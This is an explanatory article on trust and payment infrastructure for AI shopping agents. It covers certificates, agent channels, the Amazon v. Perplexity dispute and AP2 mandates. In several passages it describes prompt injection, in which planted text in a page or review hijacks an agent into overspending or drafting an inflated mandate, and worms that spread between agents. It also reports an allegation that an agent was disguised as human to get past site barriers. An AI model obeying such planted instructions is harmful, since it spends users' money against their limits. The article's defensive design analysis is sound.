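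An agent's request can also pass through several services, any of which might drop a signature or a delegation token. If the hotel assumes that a request without credentials has just come through an outdated service, dishonest services have a reason to remove them. But refusing such requests would lose the hotel honest customers whose services don't support credentials yet. The compulsory system for phones still has this problem, so a voluntary one for agents would have to deal with it for years.

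### Web certificates

Web certificates work in the opposite direction, letting visitors check a website. Before issuing a certificate for hotel.example, a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the domain. It usually asks the applicant to put a random value in the domain's DNS records or at a particular address on the site, then looks for that value. Browsers accept the certificate if the authority is on their list of trusted authorities.

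A serious weakness of this design is that any trusted authority can issue a certificate for almost any domain. In 2011, an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's domains. Someone used that certificate to intercept connections to Google. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, counted about 300,000 affected IP addresses, nearly all in Iran.

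DigiNotar discovered the break-in that July but did not warn browser makers. The attack became public in late August because Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the keys Google's sites used, showed an Iranian user a warning. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt within weeks.

Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers developed after the attack, makes false certificates easier to find, though it doesn't stop an authority from issuing one by mistake. An authority submits each new certificate to public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the certificate. Major browsers reject certificates that lack these timestamps. The hotel can watch the logs for any certificate it did not request. A log's operator can't remove an entry unnoticed, because a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole log depends on every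 certificate in it.

Price and inconvenience kept many websites from using certificates. In December 2015, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, began offering the public free certificates that software could obtain and renew automatically. The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over HTTPS rose from about 40% then to about 80% in 2020. Pressure from browsers also contributed to the rise. In 2018, for example, Chrome began to label every unencrypted page "Not secure".

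Scammers could get free certificates too. By 2023, Google observed that nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS. It replaced Chrome's padlock because many people thought the padlock meant a site was trustworthy.

Checking a company's legal name offered limited protection because different companies can share a name. Some certificate authorities sell more expensive certificates that include the legal name, which browsers used to display beside the address. In 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll legally registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained such a certificate, although the well-known payments company of that name is registered in Delaware. Identity binding for agents could fail in the same way if a hotel sees only a company's name, so the hotel would also need the registration number and country.

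Browser makers have been much stricter with certificate authorities than STI-GA has been with phone companies. Besides DigiNotar, they have withdrawn trust from Entrust and Symantec, which was once one of the largest. They can do this because an authority's certificates are of little use if major browsers reject them. They usually let existing certificates keep working for a while so that websites have time to switch.

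Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter. In 2025, browser makers and certificate authorities agreed to reduce the maximum from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Browsers have never had a fully reliable way to learn that an authority has cancelled a certificate, so a short lifetime limits how long a bad one can do harm. Renewing so many certificates by hand would be impractical, which is another reason automation matters.

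### Privacy seals and adverse selection

These three systems check who controls a name or number. A counterparty may also want to know how an agent operates, for example whether a person approves its purchases. Certifying this is harder, as TRUSTe's privacy seals for websites showed.

In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman compared TRUSTe-certified sites with the other sites on a list of more than 500,000 popular ones. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. It rated 5.4% of the certified sites as untrustworthy, but only 2.5% of the others.

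Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which an offer mainly attracts the people its provider least wants. A famous shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it. A dubious site gains much more, and because checks are lax, it pays no more than an honest one.

A small difference in demand is enough to produce his result. Suppose 2,500 of 100,000 websites are untrustworthy. If 1% of the honest sites and 2.2% of the untrustworthy ones buy seals, 975 honest sites and 55 untrustworthy ones will have them. Untrustworthy sites then make up 5.3% of the sites with seals, about twice their 2.5% share of all sites. The certifier would have to reject 30 of those 55 sites, and no honest ones, just to make a site with a seal as trustworthy as an average site.

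TRUSTe (2006) disputed the findings, replying that it turned down 12% of applicants on average and that every site it certified had to make changes first. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a certifier can reject many applicants without rejecting the right ones. A better objection is that the seal covered privacy practices, whereas SiteAdvisor measured other kinds of bad behaviour, though visitors who saw a "trust" seal probably didn't distinguish between the two. Edelman was also on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.

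Adverse selection is not inevitable. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* still finds the gap when comparing only complex commercial sites, but BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, performs better. Regular checks also matter. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping its promised annual review in more than 1,000 cases.

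### Certifying an agent's safeguards

Chan and colleagues suggest several claims that a certificate for an agent could contain. Each can stop being true in its own way:

| Claim | How a certifier could check it | How it could become false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can use only certain tools | Inspect the system that grants access | The operator connects another tool |
| A person must approve certain actions | Make the agent attempt them in a test | The operator changes the setting, or the person approves without reading |
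| The agent deletes sensitive information after use | Audit the operator's storage | A copy survives in a log |
| The agent has certain capabilities | Test it | A user modifies it or gives it new software |

Chan and colleagues hope that certificates will lead operators to compete by adding safeguards, because counterparties prefer agents that have them. They expect most demand for certificates to come from governments and regulated fields such as health. They also warn against certifying claims that nobody can yet verify, such as that an agent will never break a safety rule.

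If certification were voluntary and cheap, it could attract the wrong operators, as TRUSTe's seals did. OpenAI or Google might not bother, while an unknown company running a careless agent would have good reason to apply. Requiring every agent to have a certificate would remove this selection effect, because honest operators would have to apply too. But it would not make lax checks stricter, and almost every agent would have a certificate, much as almost every phishing site now has HTTPS.

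The bigger difference between agents and websites is how quickly the certified facts can change. The hotel usually keeps the same domain and phone number for years, but an operator can replace its agent's model overnight without changing the agent's name. Prompt injection can change an agent's behavior even faster. Ana's agent could have a valid certificate at 10:00, read a planted instruction at 10:01 and try to book the $640 room at 10:02.

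Short-lived certificates would help when an operator changes an agent's model or settings, if each renewal required fresh checks, but they can't help with an attack that takes two minutes. Automating these checks would also work less well than it did for Let's Encrypt. Software can check in seconds whether somebody controls a domain, but testing an agent's safeguards can take days of expert work, and the results may still be misleading.

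Certifiers should therefore concentrate on limits that hold even when the agent misbehaves. A certificate that Ana's agent "respects price limits" would be worth little, because an attacker could persuade the agent to ignore them. She would benefit more from a certificate that the payment system blocks any charge above $400 unless she approves it. A certifier could test this directly, and text planted on a web page could not change the payment system's rules.

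Certificates about past events also remain accurate over time. Chan and colleagues suggest that an auditor could certify after an incident that an agent had been attacked by prompt injection, which might support a request to undo its action. Ana could use such a finding in a dispute with the hotel, but the auditor would need access to logs that might contain private information.

Certifiers could also publish logs of the certificates they issue. An operator could then discover a certificate that somebody else had obtained in its name, and counterparties could see what each certifier had approved. The logs should list operators and products but not individual instances, since a public record of every instance could reveal what its user was doing.

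Researchers could use such logs to repeat Edelman's test on agents, comparing the rates of serious incidents among certified and uncertified agents that do similar work. They would also need to know how many tasks each group had carried out. If the certified agents did no better, websites would have no reason to treat them differently.

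## Separate channels for agents or the interfaces people use

Chan and colleagues use the term "agent channel" for a route that only software uses. A booking site that can't demand credentials from its human visitors could still demand them on such a route. Without an agent channel, an agent has to use the ordinary website, reading pages and pressing buttons as a person would.

The oldest kind of agent channel is an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that a service accepts from other software in a fixed format. MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024, builds on APIs. A service runs an MCP server that lists its tools, describes each one in ordinary language and specifies the inputs. An agent can then use an unfamiliar tool without a programmer first writing code for that service.

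WebMCP, a proposed web standard from engineers at Google and Microsoft, puts the tools inside the web page. An agent in Ana's browser could call the page's booking function directly instead of looking for the right button, while Ana watched the same page.

With Agent2Agent (A2A), the booking site would run its own agent. Ana's agent would send it a task, and the two would exchange messages until they finished or gave up.

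### One booking by two routes

Suppose Ana's agent is again looking for a refundable room from 12 to 14 December for at most $400. On the website, it types in the dates and reads the results as text or screenshots. It picks a room, fills in the form and presses "Reserve". The site receives page requests and then a form with a name, dates and a room number. The form has no field for Ana's price limit, because human customers keep track of their own limits.

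On the site's MCP server, the agent first asks for the list of tools and searches for rooms with one of them. It then calls another tool to make the booking. In simplified form, the call could look like this:

```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "book_room",
    "arguments": {
      "room_id": "418",
      "check_in": "2026-12-12",
      "check_out": "2026-12-14",
      "refundable_only": true,
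      "max_total_usd": 400
    }
  }
}
```

The site chose to include the last two fields, which MCP doesn't require. They let its software refuse the booking if room 418 costs $640 or is non-refundable. This protects Ana if her agent misreads a price or the price rises between the search and the booking. A hijacked agent could still write `640` and `false`, unless the site took Ana's limits from a signed record.

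| | Through the website | Through an agent interface |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | Whole pages, including ads, reviews and any hidden text | Structured results, which may still contain text from hotels or guests |
| What the site receives | Page requests and a form, perhaps from Ana's own logged-in browser | Calls to named tools with separate values, often with an access token |
| What the site can check | The account, the payment and signs of automation, plus a signature if there is one | The token's permissions, and whether the booking fits the stated limits |
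| What the site can restrict | Whatever it restricts for everyone, and any traffic it recognises as automated | Each tool separately |
| What Ana can check | The pages, if she watches | The calls and answers, if her agent service shows them to her |

Restricting each tool separately is especially useful. The site could let any agent search for rooms, require a delegation token for bookings, and offer no tool for changing an account's password. On the website, by contrast, an agent logged in as Ana can usually access everything she can.

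### The case for a separate channel

Separating some network traffic is common. Wi-Fi routers offer guest networks that limit what unfamiliar devices can do, payment companies isolate the systems that handle card data, and some hospitals keep different kinds of medical data on different networks. Chan and colleagues expect similar separation to help with agents in several ways.

A service could monitor agents more easily if they used a separate channel. Separate records of their transactions would, for example, help economists study how large numbers of agents affect a market. The service could also set rules that make sense only for agents, such as a period during which it will reverse an unintended booking.

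An API built for agents would give attackers fewer places to hide instructions. A web page can contain text in invisible colours or image changes that no person would notice, and the API can leave these out. But if the instructions in Ana's example were part of the hotel's own description of the room, the API would probably deliver them along with the price. A2A could be worse at keeping out such instructions, since the agents may exchange ordinary language throughout.

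Finally, the service could suspend agents without shutting out people. Chan and colleagues give the example of a worm, a piece of text or an image that makes an agent misbehave and pass it on to other agents. A booking site could close its agent channel until the worm was under control, while people kept booking rooms through the website.

A channel could be a block of IP addresses reserved for agents, or separate systems that route their traffic, rather than a new piece of software. A site could also treat agents differently by accident, if it monitors visitors who click faster than people can and limits what they may do. Chan and colleagues count this as an agent channel in effect, though an agent that clicks more slowly would avoid the limits.

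A service can draw agents into a separate channel by making its ordinary site less convenient for them. For instance, it can limit how many requests a visitor can make on the site and allow more on the channel. Some traditional software would also use the channel, but this does little harm because the same rules would apply to that software.

### How agents perform with APIs and with browsers

Agents might also choose a separate channel because it works better for them. Two experiments from 2025 support this, although both used models that are now well behind the best.

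*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared three agents on WebArena, a standard set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting service. An agent that could only browse completed about 15% of the tasks, one that mainly called APIs completed 29%, and a hybrid that could do either completed 39%. The hybrid's lead suggests that neither interface covered everything the tasks needed. An agent with both can use the API where a suitable function exists and the website where it doesn't.

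In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) also measured cost. They built four simulated online shops and gave agents the same tasks, from finding and comparing products to checking out, through different interfaces. One agent used the shops' web pages. The others used MCP, a question-answering interface called NLWeb, or a search over stored copies of the pages. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

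| Average per task | Web pages | The three alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.67 | 0.75 to 0.77 |
| Text processed, in tokens | About 241,000 | 47,000 to 140,000 |
| Time | 291 seconds | 50 to 62 seconds |

F1 falls when an agent misses correct products or returns wrong ones. The difference in accuracy is modest, and stronger models have probably reduced it since. The savings in text and time are more likely to last, because a better model still has to load each page, read it and decide where to click. Operators pay for the text their models process, so an agent that processes between a fifth and three-fifths as much text costs considerably less to run, and customers are more likely to wait one minute than five.

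Both experiments favored APIs because the researchers had working APIs for every site they tested, and nobody running those sites had a reason to keep agents away. Neither experiment measured whether the API agents were harder to hijack, which matters more for safety than how quickly they can find a product.

### Why services can't rely on agent channels

In 2025, agents still had trouble with websites designed for people, which gave agents a reason to prefer a simpler interface. Chan and colleagues warned that year that this might not last, and that encouraging agents to use separate channels could therefore be urgent. Products such as Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Muse now shop on ordinary websites, so a service that wants agents to use its channel has to offer them something better than the website.

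Many services would rather not deal with agents. Amazon had already blocked the crawler that collects training data for ChatGPT. Modern Retail (2025) reported that it had also added a rule against "ChatGPT-User", which fetches live information for ChatGPT. Scot Wingo, whose company helps retailers sell through agents, told Modern Retail that Amazon doesn't want to be "the back end of the internet". A shop earns money from ads and from suggesting extra purchases, and an agent may ignore both.

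A service could also offer a channel but make it worse than the website. The booking site might leave its cheapest rooms out of the API, or charge agents a fee. Ana would have trouble noticing this if her agent never looked at the website. An agent that can use both can compare them, so users have a good reason to want agents that don't depend on channels.

Some agents run on the operator's computers and can sign their requests, but others work inside the user's own browser or phone. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, points out that a service may receive the same cookies, account details and device signals from these local agents as from the customer. Software that looks for unusual behaviour may sometimes flag a likely agent, but it can't reliably establish whether the customer allowed the agent to act.

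This weakens the strongest argument for channels. If a worm spreads and the booking site closes its agent channel, an agent that can use a browser may switch to the website. Closing the channel would still slow the worm and stop agents that have no browser, but the site couldn't assume that the remaining visitors were people.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, has tested whether a website can legally keep such agents out. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can use a customer's Amazon account to find and buy products.

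Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for someone and for refusing to stop when asked. An article on Mondaq reports that Amazon also alleged Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising.

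Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar law in California. Both concern access to a computer without authorisation. The customers had authorised the Assistant to use their accounts, but Amazon had not. On 9 March 2026, the district court granted a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's agents from Amazon accounts while the case continued. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the court considered the access unauthorised regardless of the customers' permission.

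The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it that month and cancelled it on 4 August. The appeals judges focused on an earlier question: who had accessed Amazon's computers at all? Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how they understood the Assistant to work:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon.
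2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser on the user's computer follows the instructions and exchanges data with Amazon.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Mozilla and three other organisations gave the clearest version of this account in a brief supporting Perplexity. They stated that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either law.

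The judges also considered the harm to each side. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that Amazon argued the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a customer. The judges found this argument weak and abstract, and Amazon's security concerns did not convince them. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes them as writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

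The ruling concerns only a temporary order, not the final outcome, and it leaves Amazon free to sue over its terms of service. The judges also suggested that a company might itself be "accessing" a website if it exercised more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the site directly. In an earlier case that Amazon cited, the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable because the company's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook.

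This distinction could push developers who worry about unfriendly websites towards local agents, which are the worst suited to separate channels. A website can easily identify and block a cloud agent that signs its requests, and the operator's servers contact the website directly. A local agent is much harder to identify, and its developer now has a better defence against a hacking claim. Contract claims may reduce this legal advantage if Amazon can win them.

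On 18 August, Amazon asked a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the case, according to FindLaw, and the court refused on 10 September. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, alleging that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what it had told the judges. The August ruling depended on how those servers work, so the accusation could matter a great deal if Amazon proves it.

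Amazon had started blocking Muse the previous evening. It had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from the product, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). Constantin adds that Meta declined. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon began to see a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the site's conditions of use.

Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that it keeps passwords in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. About three weeks later, Meta began adding signatures to some of Muse's requests. These would address the complaint about identification, but not Amazon's main demand, that agents respect a shop's decision not to take part. Amazon compares this to a restaurant's right to stay off a food delivery app.

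That comparison is reasonable for an app that presents itself as selling the restaurant's food. It is less convincing when a customer asks software to do something the shop would let them do by hand. The same agent can fit both descriptions, so courts will have trouble telling the two cases apart.

### How public services could receive agents

Amazon can turn agents away if it accepts losing some sales. A benefits office has less freedom, because a claimant may have no other office to go to. Loosemore, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, recommends that such organisations prepare both for agents that identify themselves and for those that don't. He calls his approach Know Your Agent.

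Before carrying out a consequential request from an agent that declares itself, the service verifies the operator's signature and then checks that the person's permission is still valid and covers that exact action. It then applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or a requirement for new confirmation before anything unusual or irreversible. If the request passes, the service carries it out and sends the person a receipt, so that they can see what the agent did and challenge it. Otherwise, it refuses and gives a reason.

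If the agent doesn't declare itself, the first two checks are impossible, but the limits still work because they apply to the action whoever is clicking. Loosemore advises services to treat a logged-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a person pressed the button. A local council that followed his advice might use rules like these:

| Request | Extra check on a declared agent | Limit for everyone |
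|---|---|---|
| See how a claim is progressing | Permission to read the claim | A maximum number of requests per hour |
| Appeal a parking fine | Permission to appeal this fine | A receipt and a few days to withdraw the appeal |
| Change the bank account that receives a benefit | Permission for this particular change | Confirmation from the claimant, a notice to their old contact details and a delay before the first payment |

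The confirmation has to reach the person by a route the agent can't use. If the council emails a link and the agent can read the claimant's email, the agent can confirm its own request. A fingerprint check on the claimant's phone would be safer. But each extra step burdens people who don't use agents, some of whom already struggle with online forms. Services should therefore reserve the strictest limits for the few actions that could do serious damage.

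Loosemore's rule for declared agents, "No signature, no entry", is sensible for a separate channel, but an agent refused there can still try the ordinary website. The rule could also discourage honest operators from declaring themselves if doing so brings more checks and no benefit. A council could offset this by giving declared agents benefits such as faster answers or forms with fewer steps.

He is also unsure whether methods used for payments will suit public services. Software can easily compare a price with Ana's $400 limit, but it can't so easily check whether an agent has followed an instruction to appeal a fine "if I have a good case", or to apply for whatever support a child is entitled to. In such cases, the permission may have to name the form that the agent can submit and leave the judgement to the person.

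Loosemore acknowledges that there is little evidence that agents are about to arrive in large numbers. Visits to US shops' websites from generative AI services grew by 4,700% in the year to July 2025, but from a tiny base, and most of these visitors were people doing research. He compares the situation to smartphones in about 2008, when it was clear that their use would grow but not by how much.

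Public services already have a related problem that Know Your Agent wouldn't solve. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. People used AI to file these objections, but even if agents had filed them on their own, with valid signatures and permissions, the municipality would still have had to read five times as many as before.

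## Proving what a user allowed an agent to buy, and who pays when it errs

A hotel can rely on Ana's limits only if they come from a record that her agent could not have written alone. Mandates are meant to provide that record. The main open scheme for mandates is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 companies supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal.

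The first version of AP2 had separate mandates for the user's request, the final basket and the payment. The current version, 0.2, has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate for how much it may pay, to whom and with which card. Google has handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, which will continue standardising it.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every AI model in a purchase as a potential attacker. It therefore requires ordinary, predictable code to check the mandates and show them to the user on a screen it calls a "trusted surface". This screen can belong to the agent's app, a digital wallet or a bank's app, but an AI model can't run it.

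### When the user approves the purchase

Suppose that Ana's agent has found a refundable room for $380 and is buying it directly from the hotel while she has her phone in her hand. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase works roughly as follows:

1. The hotel signs an offer that states the room, the price and the terms.
2. The trusted surface shows Ana the offer and the card. She approves with a fingerprint, for example, and the surface signs both mandates.
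3. The agent gives the Payment Mandate to a credential provider, such as the wallet that stores Ana's card. The provider checks the mandate and returns a payment token in place of the card number.
4. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the hotel, which checks that the mandate matches its offer.
5. The hotel's payment processor checks the Payment Mandate and takes the payment. The hotel and the processor each return a signed receipt.

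Both mandates contain a fingerprint of the hotel's offer, so a thief who copies the Payment Mandate can't use it to pay for another room.

The signature can come from a key that Ana controls and that a trusted issuer, such as her bank, has vouched for. The agent's operator can instead sign with its own key once Ana has approved. This is simpler, but the hotel then has only the operator's word that Ana saw the right screen. If she later blames the operator for the booking, the main evidence of her consent will come from the operator itself.

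A wallet that OpenAI launched in November 2026 also requires the user's approval. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase, and the agent never receives the real card details. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the user reviews the items, total and card before approving, which creates a record of what they authorised. The wallet is available only to some paying subscribers in the US.

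### When the agent buys alone

If Ana wants her agent to book while she sleeps, there is no offer yet for her to approve. She signs "open" mandates instead, which contain her limits. With made-up values, they could look like this:

```
Open Checkout Mandate
  merchants:   hotel.example, harbour.example
  items:       one double room, 12-14 December
  agent key:   a52
  expires:     07:00

Open Payment Mandate
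  amount:      at most 40000 cents
  payees:      hotel.example, harbour.example
  card:        ending 4242
  linked to:   the Checkout Mandate above
  agent key:   a52
  expires:     07:00
```

When the agent finds a room, it writes "closed" mandates for that particular offer and signs them with its own key. The companies that receive them check that Ana approved the limits, that she named this agent's key, and that the offer is within those limits. If the room costs $640, the credential provider must refuse to release a payment token.

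A hotel that can't tell whether an offer meets one of Ana's conditions can return an error, and her agent can then ask her to approve the purchase herself. AP2 requires companies to reject any condition their software doesn't recognise. This may lose some bookings, but it's much safer than ignoring the condition.

Somebody still has to write the limits down correctly. The agent drafts the mandates, so a hijacked agent could ask Ana to sign one for $4,000, and she would have to notice the extra zero. Developers could make a similar mistake, because the documentation defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents but gives `100.50` as an example.

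AP2 is also weak at preventing an agent from reusing an open mandate. Reuse is forbidden unless the previous purchase attempt failed, but the agent's own software has to enforce this. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject a second purchase but don't have to. Version 0.2 doesn't cover an agent that passes a mandate to a sub-agent, so Ana's booking agent from stays.example would need some other form of permission.

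### What the hotel and the bank can see

AP2 splits the records so that each company receives only what it needs:

| Record | Who signs it | Who receives it from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed Checkout Mandate | Ana or the operator if she is present, otherwise the agent | The hotel |
| Closed Payment Mandate | The same | The credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |
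| Open mandates, used only if Ana is absent | Ana or the operator | The same companies as the matching closed mandate |

The hotel sees that Ana allowed this room, but it doesn't see the other hotels on her list. It also doesn't need to see her $400 limit, which appears only in the Payment Mandate. Hiding the limit protects her from a hotel that would raise its price to $399. But AP2 lets one company fill several roles, so a hotel that processes its own payments would see the limit.

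The payment companies see the amount, the hotel and the card, but only a fingerprint of the offer. The bank that issued Ana's card may see even less, because AP2 allows but doesn't require others to share the Payment Mandate with it. Yet Ana will complain to that bank if the booking goes wrong. To judge her complaint, the bank would need the Checkout Mandate from the hotel or the agent's operator, and AP2 doesn't yet provide an automatic way to request it.

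PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that six banks want agent purchases to include an auditable record of what the customer asked for.

### Schemes from Visa, Mastercard and EMVCo

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, mainly helps a shop distinguish an approved shopping agent from a malicious bot. It builds on the request signatures that Web Bot Auth uses. The agent's signed messages can also help the shop recognise a returning customer or match a payment to a card. They show that Visa trusts the agent, but don't by themselves show that Ana wanted a particular room.

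Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, from March 2026 and still a draft, defines a chain of signed credentials as evidence that an agent stayed within the authority a person, such as Ana, gave it. It overlaps heavily with AP2's mandates, and Mastercard designed it to work with them. AP2 sets out the steps of a purchase, while Verifiable Intent is a format for evidence that other shopping protocols could also use. The Paypers reports that Verifiable Intent gives merchants enough information to decide whether to ask for further confirmation when the user isn't present for a purchase. As in AP2, no single company sees the whole record, according to Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments*.

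EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, is working on standing permissions. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. Each purchase can seem acceptable on its own while the total exceeds the limit. AP2 has a budget condition for this, but someone must track the total, and a company that handles only some of the purchases can't.

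In a draft framework published on 1 September, EMVCo (2026) proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer where payment companies could register, look up and update a customer's permission before, during and after a purchase. EMVCo says this would add to signed records such as Verifiable Intent. It asked for comments by the end of September and has said only that further specifications may follow. Whoever runs the shared record would learn a lot about people's plans and spending, so the rules on access will be important.

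### Why "unauthorised" is contested

Banks must usually refund payments that a customer didn't authorise, but Ana's bank may not have to refund her, because she gave her agent a way to pay. The US law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) gives the example of an agent that uses a customer's debit card to buy 260 chicken nuggets.

In the US, Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. But if the consumer gave someone the card or another means of access, that person's transfers count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank otherwise. The official commentary applies this even when the person exceeds their authority. If Ana lends her brother her card for groceries and he buys a television, the bank doesn't have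 to refund her.

A bank could argue that an agent is like the brother. The comparison isn't exact, because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, but the bank could reply that the operator is the person with access, or that Ana made the payment herself using the agent as a tool. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit treated a shopping agent as its user's tool. That case concerned hacking law and doesn't decide who pays for a mistaken purchase, but a bank could use a ruling that favoured agents to argue against their users.

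Mandates give Ana a better reply. If her wallet was supposed to release money only for rooms up to $400, she can argue that she never gave the agent access to anything more, as if she had handed her brother $400 in cash instead of her card. No regulation specifies whether this argument succeeds.

Regulation Z covers credit cards and limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. It has a similar rule for people who exceed their authority. But it also lets Ana dispute a charge for services that the hotel didn't provide as agreed. She can raise some claims against the hotel with her card company too, subject to conditions on the price and the hotel's location. Regulation E gives debit card users no equivalent right.

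Card networks add their own rules on chargebacks, in which Ana's bank takes the money back from the hotel's bank. The hotel can contest a chargeback with evidence. The usual grounds for one are fraud, a processing error, or a problem with what the merchant sold, such as a room that didn't match its description. The networks' protections often go beyond the law, and generally promise that cardholders won't pay for unauthorised transactions. But a purchase by an agent that misunderstood its user doesn't fit neatly under any of these grounds.

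Under EU and UK payment law, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. If Ana denies consenting, the bank has to prove that the payment was properly authenticated, and a record that someone used her card or app isn't necessarily enough. The bank can still refuse a refund if she was grossly negligent, and it might allege this if she gave an agent her banking password.

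Purchases without the user present fit these rules badly. For most online payments, the customer must pass a strong security check tied to a specific amount and payee. An open mandate sets only a maximum amount, and it may list several hotels as possible payees. If a merchant initiates a payment whose exact amount the customer didn't approve, she can sometimes reclaim it within eight weeks if it was higher than she could reasonably have expected. That right could help with agent purchases, although legislators wrote it with payments such as direct debits and car hire in mind.

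### Four versions of the hotel booking

Under these rules, the result depends on what went wrong. In the table, Ana has signed open mandates with a $400 limit and pays by card.

| What happened | What the records prove | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A thief books a room with Ana's stolen card details | Nobody presented a mandate for the booking | The hotel or Ana's bank |
| The agent books a $640 room | The price was above Ana's limit | Ana's bank in the EU or UK, at least at first; unclear in the US |
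| The agent books a $390 room that is not refundable | The price was within her limit; the refund condition may appear only in her chat | Ana, unless the operator compensates her |
| The agent books a suitable $380 room and Ana regrets it | Everyone did what the mandate allowed | Ana |

A purchase made with a **stolen credential** is ordinary card fraud. US law limits Ana's loss to $50 on a credit card, while the limit for a debit card depends on how quickly she reports the theft. In the EU she might pay up to €50, and in the UK up to £35. If the booking was online, the hotel usually bears the rest, but her bank usually does if it confirmed the payment through 3-D Secure, an extra check that some online payments require.

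The case would be harder if the thief had taken over Ana's account with the agent service. The thief could use the real agent and the mandates she had already signed, and the records would look exactly like those of a genuine booking. The mandates would at least keep the thief's spending below $400 and limit the choice of hotels.

If every company followed AP2, the payment for the $640 room would fail. If it succeeds, the records show that somebody accepted a payment they should have refused. The signed receipts help to identify the company responsible, but AP2 doesn't make that company pay.

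In the EU or UK, Ana has a strong case that consent to $400 isn't consent to $640. In the US, her bank may say that she gave the agent access and must accept the result. If she uses the hotel room while disputing the charge, the payment no longer counts as unauthorised, because she has benefited from it. If the hotel planted the text that misled her agent, she could accuse it of misrepresentation. That claim wouldn't help if a stranger had hidden the text in a review, since the hotel would have done nothing wrong.

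**The $390 non-refundable room.** All the payment checks pass. AP2 defines conditions for merchants, items, amounts, payment dates and several other things, but not for refunds. Ana's agent could list only the product codes of refundable rooms, but it would need to know those codes before she signed. Developers can also add a "refundable" condition, but the hotel's software would have to support it.

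The hotel's signed offer can include its cancellation terms, as an example in AP2's documentation does. The hotel can then show that it disclosed the terms, that the agent accepted them and that the price was below $400. UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, describes the checkout mandate as proof that "protects business". Ana's best evidence is her conversation with the agent, which shows that the operator's software dropped her condition. This could support a claim against the operator but gives her bank little reason to take money from the hotel.

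The result would be different if the mandate had included the refund condition and the hotel's software had ignored it. Ana could then show that the hotel accepted a booking it knew, or should have known, she hadn't allowed. But if she had approved the room on her phone with her fingerprint, that approval would be evidence against her even if she hadn't read the cancellation terms.

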